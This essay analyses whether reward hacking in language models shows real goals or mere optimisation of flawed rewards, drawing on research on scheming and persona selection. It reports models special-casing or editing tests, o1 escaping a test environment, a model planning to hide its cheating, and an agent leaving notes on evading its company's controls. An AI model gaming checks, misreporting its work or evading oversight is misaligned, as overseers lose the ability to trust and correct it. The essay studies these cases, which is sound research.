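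Suppose a model has been editing the tests for its date function, and the developer makes the test file read-only. If the model's goal is to pass the tests, it should look for another exploit, such as special-casing the five dates. If it merely has a habit of editing test files, it should try the edit, fail and perhaps try again. Now suppose the developer instead leaves the file editable but convinces the model that the score will come from a separate copy of the tests. Editing the file would no longer help it pass, so a model with that goal should stop, while a model with the habit would probably continue.

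The evidence on blocked routes favours a goal. The o1 episode is a good example, and so are the workarounds that Rogero collects.

Useless actions suggest habit rather than goal pursuit. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5 percent of unrelated queries, apparently because training had rewarded calculator use. Astral Codex Ten counts this as a goal of repeating actions that worked before. But the sum didn't help the user or raise any score, and if this behaviour counts as a goal, so does every learned behaviour. The goal-pursuit theory is stronger if it uses "goal" only for outcomes.

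A third kind of evidence is how strongly a model prefers to pass the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 mostly stopped cheating once it could ask for human help. A system that reliably steered towards a pass would not give one up so easily.

A lasting goal should show up on unrelated tasks and in new conversations, and it should affect the model's choices when no test is apparent. But passing the current test could be a real goal even if it disappears when the session ends.

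### Three meanings of "spontaneous"

Descriptions of this behaviour as spontaneous or emergent conflate three claims: that nobody told the model to cheat, that training never rewarded cheating, and that the model did not copy the idea from text.

The first claim is usually true, and some models have cheated against express instructions. Developers do tell models to succeed, however. Alexander grants that the AI in the Hugging Face case was in some sense doing what it was told, since OpenAI had asked it to answer the question and presumably had not forbidden it to hack other companies. But "that's how misalignment was always going to work", Alexander writes. In the field's best-known thought experiment, an AI also follows its instruction, which is to make as many paperclips as possible, and converts the whole world into paperclips.

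The claim that training never rewarded the cheating is much weaker. Anthropic traced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing to reinforcement learning. Rogero calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful cheating during training strengthens the tendency to cheat, and cites some direct evidence from Alibaba's Qwen team. The o1 episode is a better candidate for unrewarded behaviour, since Soares points out that o1 was trained mostly on maths puzzles, not on breaking into computers. But training on hard puzzles does reward persistence and odd solutions, and people outside OpenAI can't check what else o1 encountered in training. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* leaves open whether reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat even when every reward is correct, or only when some cheating succeeds during training.

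Copying is the hardest explanation to rule out, because pretraining text contains programmers' shortcuts, hacking manuals and stories about disobedient machines. *AIs Will Increasingly Attempt Shenanigans* presents the dispute as a dialogue. Alice objects that a misbehaving model is only role-playing and echoing its training data. Bob replies that this may be so, but the model will still misbehave, with the same consequences. This is a fair reply about danger, but Bob concedes Alice's point about causes, because a model acting out a familiar character has not developed an aim through being trained to succeed.

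Yudkowsky and Soares need only the first of these claims. Their theory holds that training creates the drives, so they have no reason to deny that rewards were involved. This puts them closer to the optimisation reading than the talk of creatures suggests. The remaining disagreement is about whether the rewards produce a collection of tendencies to act in certain ways, or something in the model that pursues an outcome by whatever means it can find.

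### Knowing better without a known aim

Knowing that a model recognised a cheat is not enough to show that it has a goal of its own. A model that cheats knowingly might be pursuing a high score, the user's approval or an end to the session. It might also have received two conflicting demands. Mounk suggested this to Soares about a chatbot that gave a user harmful encouragement, although chatbots will say, if asked, that such answers are wrong. He guessed that training had pulled the model towards both pleasing users and obeying its developer's restrictions. A coding model that has to make the tests pass without changing them is in a similar position, and it can still describe the demand it doesn't follow.

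Some models may not see a conflict. Rogero quotes a benchmark study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. Rogero presents this as evidence that the hacking is deliberate, but Thaman took it to suggest that models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that regards its exploit as legitimate is acting deliberately without defying anyone.

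Alexander describes a case in which defiance is harder to deny. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos came across the answer key on a misconfigured machine. Anthropic was running a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and its output showed Mythos planning how to cover its tracks. If the translation is accurate, at least one model knew it was breaking the rules and carried on. Alexander claims no more than that, and the case still doesn't identify the model's aim. A model could want to hide its cheating to protect its score, or simply because text about cheating so often goes on to describe concealment.

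Yudkowsky and Soares reply more generally that they don't need to identify the aim. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they argue that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary conditions, so we can only distinguish them in unusual cases. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* adds that what matters is which mechanisms produce the good behaviour, and what those mechanisms would pursue in a far more capable system. Cheating on tests does count against the idea that these models simply want to help. But we can't use a drive that nobody can name to predict what a model will do next, which was the reason for attributing goals to it.

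### A theory that fits too much

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, press this point hardest. The three are founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They quote an online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book that offers six kinds of evidence for "alien drives", including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks, blackmail in test scenarios and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic. In their view all six are recognisably human failings, so the list supports "human drives" better. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory but discount good behaviour, because a trained chatbot would act friendly whatever it wanted. That leaves no behaviour that could count against the theory.

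They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so they expect its results to follow the training data much more closely, as when a child raised among people who condemn lending at interest comes to condemn it too. This suggests that a developer who rewards a coding model for passing tests will get a model that passes tests, and coding models have more or less turned out that way.

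One commenter on the essay replied that preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. Another argued that some risks follow logically from a system's design and may not appear until it is very capable. These points support the book's warning about the future, but they don't make today's cheating better evidence for it.

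Soares has a stronger answer, because it involves a prediction that could have failed. Soares says that tenacity and a taste for weird, clever solutions first appeared when developers began training models to solve problems as well as to predict text, as the theory implied. The same behaviour in models trained only to imitate text would have counted heavily against the theory. But the optimisation reading predicts the same timing, since this was also when developers began rewarding models on a large scale for passing automatic checks.

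A better, though still imperfect, test would be whether more capable models cheat more. One might expect them to if drive and competence are the same thing, as Soares argues. Rogero's review finds mixed results. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally do cheat more, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern with Claude as the exception, and the SpecBench benchmark found the opposite. But a more driven model could put its drive into solving the task honestly. The theory doesn't predict which will happen, which is partly why the mixed results don't refute it.

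*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) examines the evidence that AI systems "scheme" and argues that many of the methods are not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. That criticism also applies to sceptics who treat the same transcripts as proof that models have no goals.

### How long the goal lasts

Mounk raised another objection with Soares about the o1 episode. The testers gave o1 a goal, and it reached that goal by a route they hadn't foreseen. Mounk found this worrying, but he thought it looked like a failure to specify the task properly and saw no need to infer a deeper desire. Most of the cheating in coding and hacking tests fits this description. The model pursues a passing score on its current task, and nothing in a typical transcript suggests that it wants anything afterwards.

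Soares replied that the episode was meant only to show initiative, and that the question of what AIs want comes later in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* that current language models are not coherent across all contexts and don't seem to steer towards the same sort of outcome in each. By their own definition, then, today's models want things only within particular contexts.

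They worry anyway because they see drive and competence as linked. Longer projects require aims that survive more interruptions, so models that can manage such projects should have more persistent aims. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander calls the break-in the most standard expectation imaginable for anyone who had read the literature on AI risk. Alexander compares people who found the limited damage reassuring to a cancer patient who decides the disease can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough.

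The comparison with cancer assumes that cheating on tests is an early stage of pursuing lasting aims. A doctor can expect a cancer to grow because, for example, it grew in earlier patients, but no earlier AI has gone from cheating on tests to pursuing lasting aims. Evidence of a model working towards something beyond its current task would help the case. Alexander quotes a Reuters report that comes close, in which one of OpenAI's agents left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's internal controls. The agent may have had a lasting aim of escaping control, but it could equally have learned that leaving notes helps the next attempt score higher.

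## The case that it is ordinary optimisation of a flawed reward

If reward hacking is ordinary optimisation of a flawed reward, we should expect an agent to leave notes when notes have raised earlier scores. Supporters of this view need to show only that a flawed reward would lead to the same behaviour in models without aims, not that models actually lack them. A small calculation provides much of the support for this claim.

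### Five rounds of training

Suppose the date function is hard enough to write that honest attempts pass its five tests only 30 percent of the time, while attempts that special-case the five dates pass 90 percent. The model initially special-cases in 1 percent of its attempts. In each round, the developer collects a batch of attempts, discards the failures and trains the model on the rest until its new attempts contain the same mix of honest and special-cased code as the passing ones did.

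Of the first 1,000 attempts, 10 are special-cased, and 9 of those pass. The other 990 are honest, and 297 of those pass. Special-casing therefore accounts for 9 of the 306 passes, or 2.9 percent, and this becomes its share of attempts in the next round. In general, if p is the share in one round, the share in the next is

p′ = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)).

Each round multiplies the ratio of special-cased to honest attempts by 0.9/0.3, or 3. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so after five rounds it is 3⁵ to 99, or 243 to 99.

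| Rounds of training | Special-cased attempts | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are honest and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.6% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 42.9% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 45.0% | 57.0% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 72.6% | 8.7% |

Over five rounds, the pass rate more than doubles, but the share of passes that come from honest code falls from 97 percent to 12 percent. A developer who watches only the pass rate would miss that fall.

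The calculation uses two pass rates and a starting frequency, with no term for a goal. It would work equally well for bacteria if a resistant strain survived an antibiotic three times as often as other strains.

Suppose the developer closes the loophole by adding hidden tests on other dates, so that special-cased code passes only 10 percent of the time. Each round then cuts the odds of special-casing to a third of what they were, and five more rounds bring it back down to 1 percent. If special-cased code never passes, one round removes it. If honest and special-cased code both passed 90 percent of the time, training would stop favouring special-casing but would leave it at 71 percent.

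An impossible task has the opposite effect. If one of the five tests contains a wrong answer, no honest attempt passes, so all the passing attempts are special-cased and a single round raises special-casing from 1 to 100 percent. Special-casing can also become the majority habit when only a minority of tasks are impossible. Suppose honest and special-cased code both pass 90 percent of the time on sound tasks, but one task in ten is impossible. Honest attempts then pass 81 percent of the time overall, while special-cased attempts still pass 90 percent. The odds of special-casing therefore grow by a ninth each round, and it accounts for most attempts after 44 rounds.

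If the model never tries the exploit, training cannot reinforce it. A very rare exploit may be almost as safe. If special-casing occurs once in a million attempts and each round has 1,000 attempts, it will appear about once in a thousand rounds, and training will probably have finished by then. Language models are unlikely to start with no chance of trying an exploit, though, because their training data includes a great deal of code by people who took shortcuts.

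Unlike this calculation, real training changes the parameters in small steps, and honest attempts become more successful along the way. If they came to pass 60 percent of the time, the odds of special-casing would grow by only half in each round. The calculation also can't rule out goals, because every figure in the table would be the same if the special-cased attempts came from a model whose goal was to pass.

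### How rarely a proxy is safe

Five tests are a poor check on a date function, and a careful developer would write more. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect reward is safe to optimise. They call two reward functions hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

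J₁(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under the first reward function, and J₂(π) is its expected total reward under the second. In the date example, let the first function reward passing the tests and the second reward code that works. Honest coding scores 0.3 on the first function, and special-casing scores 0.9. Special-casing scores 0 on the second function, and honest coding scores 0.3 again if honest code that passes the tests also works. Switching from honest coding to special-casing then raises the first score and lowers the second, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

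The paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot also earns points for the bedroom, the reward is safe despite leaving out the kitchen, because changing which rooms are cleaned never raises the robot's reward while lowering the owner's.

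That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and another cleans the attic only if a coin lands heads. The owner prefers the first, which earns a full point on the true measure, while the second averages half a point. But the reward for attics and bedrooms gives the first robot nothing and the second an average of half a point.

By the general theorem, the same happens with any two rewards that rank behaviour differently, unless one is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Two such rewards weight those frequencies differently, so if a policy can shift the frequencies a little in any direction, some shift will raise one sum and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues also show that this remains true among policies that already score close to the maximum on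 the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it takes into account good behaviour that the proxy would never lead a system to find. Under this definition, the reward for a robot learning to wash dishes is hackable because the robot could solve climate change, even though it is unlikely to do so while learning to wash dishes. They cite an experiment in which optimising flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

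*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what worries developers. It starts with a proxy that tracks the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref), where r is the true reward, π* is the best policy for the proxy and π_ref is the reference policy. The five tests are hackable under this definition. Their pass rate closely tracked whether the original model's code worked, but the policy that maximises the pass rate always special-cases the tests and never produces a working function.

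### Clever solutions to the wrong problem

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to the way people specify tasks, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which was an easy way to raise that face and earn the reward without stacking the blocks.

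Krakovna and colleagues see the same ingenuity in Move 37, which astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. People admire the move because AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win and had rewarded it for winning. The researchers know of no objective way to separate such solutions from the flipped block. The difference is what the designers wanted, so a surprising exploit is no better evidence of a hidden aim than a surprising move in Go.

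Some of these cases would look like deception if a language model were involved. In one, people judged from video whether a robotic hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. This fooled the judges, and their approval reinforced the behaviour, although the hand had no concept of a judge.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. If reward hacking is ordinary optimisation, cheating should therefore become more sophisticated as models improve, unless graders improve as quickly. Rogero's review documents this trend, but the trend isn't evidence for goal pursuit over optimisation, because we would expect it under either reading.

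### A network that recognised hospitals

Nobody would suspect the models used in medical imaging of having a mind. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2 percent of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured how often a network ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A rule that used only the hospital to rank images scored 0.861.

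A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two institutions combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on either institution alone, scoring 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, because identifying the hospital helps only when the test mixes hospitals. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right more than 99.9 percent of the time for both institutions. It could use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

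The researchers then deliberately varied the size of the loophole. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both halves had a pneumonia rate of 5 percent, the network scored 0.739 on images from these two institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9 percent at Mount Sinai and 1 percent at NIH, the first score rose to 0.860 and the Indiana score fell to 0.650. At 9.9 and 0.1 percent, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the scores on Mount Sinai and NIH images rose with the size of the loophole, as in the worked example.

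The X-ray classifier had no actions to choose between and no information about what the doctors wanted. Strictly speaking, it had no reward either, since its training compared its answers with labels. Rogero still counts this as reward hacking, because one measure was used as a proxy for another. The case shows that optimisation can produce a shortcut without a goal, and that removing the shortcut's advantage removes the shortcut. But the classifier can't plan or get around an obstacle, so the case doesn't show whether optimisation also explains those abilities in o3.

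### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that users noticed in ChatGPT, which had begun to mention small creatures often in its metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with GPT-5.4.

The first clue came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. It produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give outputs with these words a higher score.

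OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common with those instructions, they increased by almost the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for it to imitate. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

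OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so in the coding tool Codex the company instructed the model never to talk about such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

METR explained o3's cheating on unrewarded tests as a habit carried over from training. The spread of the goblins beyond the Nerdy setting shows that a rewarded habit can carry over in this way, so cheating where there is no reward is not in itself a sign of a goal. Still, a favourite word is much simpler than a working exploit. OpenAI's evidence also comes from comparing outputs, and its account doesn't describe the more direct test of retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward.

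### What reward does to a model

In 2022 Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the agent doesn't have to want the reward or even represent it. He was disputing the common description of reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to want reward.

Turner imagines a robot that collects rubbish while a person presses a button to reward it. When the person presses the button, the robot's network is processing the rubbish, the bin and its own grip, so the reward strengthens the routines that recognise rubbish and put it away. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it still has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a decision to press buttons. A robot that had come to care about tidying might avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer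 tidied.

One reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, and so should produce agents that want it. Turner answers that selection favours everything that correlates with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Like Soares, Turner compares training to evolution, but uses the comparison to argue that agents do not want reward by default.

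This argument only partly supports the optimisation reading. Turner says that reward strengthens computations, but doesn't conclude that trained systems have no aims. The rubbish robot may well end up with one, and a coding model trained on bad tests could similarly acquire a real drive to make tests pass without caring about the reward score its trainers record.

Turner has since corrected part of the 2022 argument, which assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In a later essay, Turner accepts that language models start this training with the concept of reward because they have read about it. If a model reasons that the grader checks only five dates, and the resulting code passes, training can strengthen that reasoning too. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training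 to produce a model that puts the reward signal above the task.

### Misalignment as an engineering problem

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor define a misaligned AI as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. They explain that the system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture the intent because objectives are hard to specify completely. This definition assumes the optimisation reading and has no obvious place for the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong aim from a correct reward.

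They say reinforcement learning is notorious for causing trouble when it optimises a single objective over a long period, as with the CoastRunners boat. They propose studying designs less prone to specification gaming. In open-ended settings, they expect agents built like the boat to be more ineffective than dangerous. They also accept that leading models have shown some deception, which they call "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one".

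They are calm mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. They imagine asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never advance to more important work. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could find out.

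Reward hacking is a difficult case for this argument, because a system that hacks its tests passes them. Anthropic's user testing missed the special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but automated classifiers found it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of an engineering fault. The argument also depends on organisations adopting AI gradually enough for such checks to work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that advanced AI will not spread slowly.

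### The boat could not have known better

The boat had only its score to describe the task, whereas o3 also had a description in plain English, and on at least one task it could recognise that its plan went against the user's intention. A flawed reward explains why a system with no other guidance goes wrong. It seems a weaker explanation when a system can describe the right behaviour but does something else, and weaker still if it looks for another exploit when the first one fails.

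The best reply is that training doesn't teach a model to act on its knowledge of what users want unless the grader rewards doing so. If every special-cased attempt in the worked example began with an accurate statement of what the developer wanted, the pass rates would still be 90 and 30 percent. Special-casing would therefore spread just as fast, and the accurate statements would spread with it. If thinking about the grader made the exploits more reliable, training would strengthen that thinking too.

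The same reasoning covers persistence. Attempts that go on to a second exploit after the first fails will pass more often than attempts that stop there, so training will favour them. A flawed reward can therefore strengthen planning, persistence and knowledge of the user's intention. A chain of thought that mentions reward doesn't settle the matter either. TurnTrout's later essay notes that the word may be loose shorthand for doing well, or an imitation of how AIs talk in the text the model has read.

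This reply works, but it requires a large concession. A model that understands its grader, plans around it and tries again when blocked fits Soares's description of wanting quite well, whatever training process produced it. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, adopts a similarly modest notion of a goal, drawn from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which chess programs already have goals. On this view, a system has a goal if attributing one helps to predict, understand or control what it does. This is typically the case when the system aims for the same state in many situations and keeps aiming for it when disturbed.

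If that is all a goal amounts to, "it has a goal" and "it optimised a flawed reward" can both be true of the same model, since the first describes what training produced and the second describes how. The two readings conflict only if the optimisation reading includes the stronger claim that training produces only habits. The pneumonia network and the goblins fit that claim, but o1's escape from its test environment when the intended route was closed fits it less well.

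### What would count against it

Barnett and colleagues objected that no behaviour could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. The same objection may apply to the optimisation reading, because a supporter can always suppose that some past reward favoured whatever a model has just done.

The explanation in the worked example can be tested. If special-cased code passes less often than honest code throughout training, special-casing should become rarer. If it became more common instead, the reward for passing could not be the reason. The habit should also fade when developers close the loophole and keep training, so a form of cheating that survived many rounds of lost reward would be strong evidence against this reading. So would a model that repeatedly gave up reward in training to pursue something no reward had ever favoured. Turner's narrower thesis about the reward signal is easier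 to test, because Turner has published criteria for a result that would refute it.

Spillover makes these tests harder to apply. Once supporters accept that goblins can spread from one setting to others, they can explain almost any unrewarded cheating as a habit learned elsewhere. To avoid this, they have to identify the reward responsible and check that it favours the behaviour. OpenAI's comparison was such a check, because it could have shown that goblins made no difference to the Nerdy reward. Nobody outside the company can do the same for o3's exploits without the rewards and transcripts from its training.

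## Two readings in between: reward-seeking and learned character

Suppose OpenAI released o3's training records, and they showed that graders had rewarded the exploits. We would then know why o3 cheats, but not whether training had given it a habit or a goal.

On two further readings, such training might teach the model to work out what its grader rewards and produce that, or to behave like the sort of character who cheats.

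### One reward, several motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris treat training as selection among "cognitive patterns", the computations in a model that influence its actions. Some patterns are motives, which favour actions the model believes will lead to a certain result. The result can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. They use the word "motive" only to predict behaviour, so a motive needn't correspond to a separate part of the network.

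They then trace a chain of causes for a coding model. Its code passes tests, which raises its reward. The reward gives the patterns that produced the code more influence over the finished model, and that influence might eventually bring power in the world. Motives aimed at quite different links in this chain can all produce high-scoring code. A model might have a collection of narrow motives, such as hard-coding the answer whenever a test is wrong. It might seek the reward itself. Or it might be a "schemer", which has a long-term goal, such as a world full of paperclips, and scores well to keep its influence until then. A model with the motive the developer intended scores slightly lower than any of these, because it aims only to follow instructions and so gives up the reward for passing faulty tests.

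The scores in the date function example are little help in identifying a model's motive. In the earlier calculation, special-casing rose from 1 percent of attempts to 71.1 percent in five rounds. Suppose that of the first 10 special-cased attempts, 6 came from habit, 3 from a wish to please the grader and 1 from a hidden long-term aim. All three kinds pass 90 percent of the time, so their shares grow at the same rate. After five rounds they make up 42.6, 21.3 and 7.1 percent of attempts, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, so training has made all three more common without favouring any of them.

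More varied training can separate them. Suppose the developer now changes the test dates for every task but leaves the answers in a file the model can read. Hard-coding the old dates passes only 10 percent of the time, while a model trying to please the grader finds the file and passes 90 percent. A single round changes the ratio of habit to grader-pleasing from 2:1 to 2:9. Mallen and Shlegeris expect broad motives to gain on narrow ones for this reason, much as language models learn general patterns instead of memorising texts. But they add that a developer who uses only a few kinds of grader could end up with a model that has a separate narrow motive for each.

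The hidden long-term aim would also lead the model to the answer file, so variety doesn't distinguish it from grader-pleasing. Other considerations might, but they conflict. Almost any long-term aim gives a model a reason to score well, so there are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers. One reader replied that this count proves nothing without an account of which solutions neural networks tend to find. An argument for reward-seeking is that a schemer has to reason from its aim to the score each time, which takes longer. Since the conclusion in training is always to get the reward, the extra reasoning may disappear.

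Training might also change a model's beliefs instead of its motives. If an honest model loses reward for failing a faulty test, it might come to believe that developers want hard-coded answers. This would fit o3's insistence, on some of METR's tasks, that the user wanted its exploit. A model with that belief should stop once developers convince it otherwise.

The selection argument is better at showing what we can't infer from high scores than at predicting which motive a model will have. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real models to be perfectly adapted to their rewards, and think many finish training without ever trying exploits that would have increased their reward. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the argument leaves out models' own reflection on their motives, which might matter most. It also explains that the motive behind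 a cheat is worth knowing because a more capable model that wanted reward would have reason to invent new ways of getting it, whereas a collection of narrow motives tuned to past training probably wouldn't lead to unprecedented strategies.

### Reward as an end and as a means

The idea of a model that studies its grader predates the recent coding cases. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) called it "situationally-aware reward hacking" in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They define situational awareness as a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including how its supervisors will react. Such a model could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw only when it predicted that nobody would notice.

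Ngo and colleagues cite a precursor from 2001, in which simulated organisms evolved to recognise an evaluation, stop their unwanted behaviour and resume it afterwards. Those organisms understood nothing about evaluators, so selective good behaviour alone doesn't prove awareness. Ngo and colleagues also point out that a developer who penalises every exploit supervisors catch is still rewarding the ones they miss. When the visible cheating stops, the model may have become honest, or it may still be cheating in ways supervisors don't notice.

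A model might seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares these motives to those of two employees at a widget company, one who values good performance reviews in themselves and one who wants them in order to get a raise and buy a nicer house. A model like the first employee wants high reward on the current "episode", roughly the stretch of work over which training pushes it to score well, and doesn't care what happens later. A model like the second scores well because that helps it get something else it wants. For example, it might expect its trainers to change its goals if it scores poorly.

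A third employee tries to make the widgets the company asks for and never thinks about reviews. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. If it learns to pursue coins, it gets as much reward as a model that pursues reward itself, but it has no reason to tamper with the coin counter. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise classifies hard-coded answers to faulty tests as rote behaviour, not reward-seeking.

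Developers can use an "honest test" to find out whether a model seeks reward, and why. They give the model real control over its own reward inside an isolated system, and truthfully tell it so. A model that values reward on the episode for its own sake should take the reward, even if the developers will retrain it afterwards. A schemer may decline and wait for a better opportunity. But a model may not believe the offer. Redwood Research warns that training against the results could teach the model to distrust such offers, or could favour motives that are harder to detect.

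The distinction between seeking reward as an end and as a means is also not always clear. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a forum post, points out that a model might want reward for every copy of itself instead of only for the current episode. The two motives are very similar, but the wider one gives the model a reason to care about what happens after the task.

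Reward-seeking of either kind would be hard to train away. Scattering the coins fixed the CoinRun agent because "go right" stopped earning the reward. A reward-seeker would adapt to each new grader, and as Højmark and colleagues explain, training can't penalise it for predicting the grader correctly. How it would behave without a grader is less clear, since there would be no approval to seek. Redwood Research thinks it might act as though it were still in training, in case it was.

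Turner now accepts that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and adds that their training data also includes claims that clever AIs always pursue reward. A model that has learned to see itself as a clever AI might then pursue reward too.

### Playing the cheat

That last suggestion is a special case of the character reading. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because it can't predict the next line of a story without some grasp of what the characters believe and want. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant that users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and they expect training on the example to make the Assistant more like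 that character.

Invented numbers can illustrate how training on one cheat could change a model's behaviour outside coding. Suppose the model initially assigns a 95 percent probability to the Assistant being conscientious and 5 percent to it being a corner-cutter. On a hard task, a conscientious programmer special-cases the tests 1 percent of the time and a corner-cutter 50 percent. If training presents a special-cased answer as the Assistant's, the probability that the Assistant is a corner-cutter rises to about 72 percent (odds of 5 × 50 to 95 × 1). A corner-cutter probably also exaggerates its results and hides its mistakes, so those traits become more likely too.

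Suppose instead that the prompt had asked for special-cased code, and that both characters would have complied equally often. The probability of a corner-cutter would stay at 5 percent, because the answer would be no evidence of character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. Real training doesn't explicitly calculate these probabilities, but the comparison explains why inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a behaviour is allowed, might stop cheating from spreading to other misconduct.

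Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to play a character from descriptions of it. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, with no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Another study found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Stories about cheating AIs could similarly teach a model to play a cheating character, and rewarding cheating could then make the model more likely to adopt that character.

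In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) found patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned characters. The pattern for a toxic character most strongly controlled whether a model trained on narrow misconduct misbehaved more broadly. According to Marks and colleagues, the same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. This supports the idea that training brings out characters the model had already learned, though it doesn't show that the same thing happens when o3 rigs a timer.

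A learned character can have aims, but they should be recognisably human. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, not from unpredictable alien drives. This fits Barnett and colleagues' complaint that the supposedly alien misconduct of today's models looks rather human. But Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything a model does.

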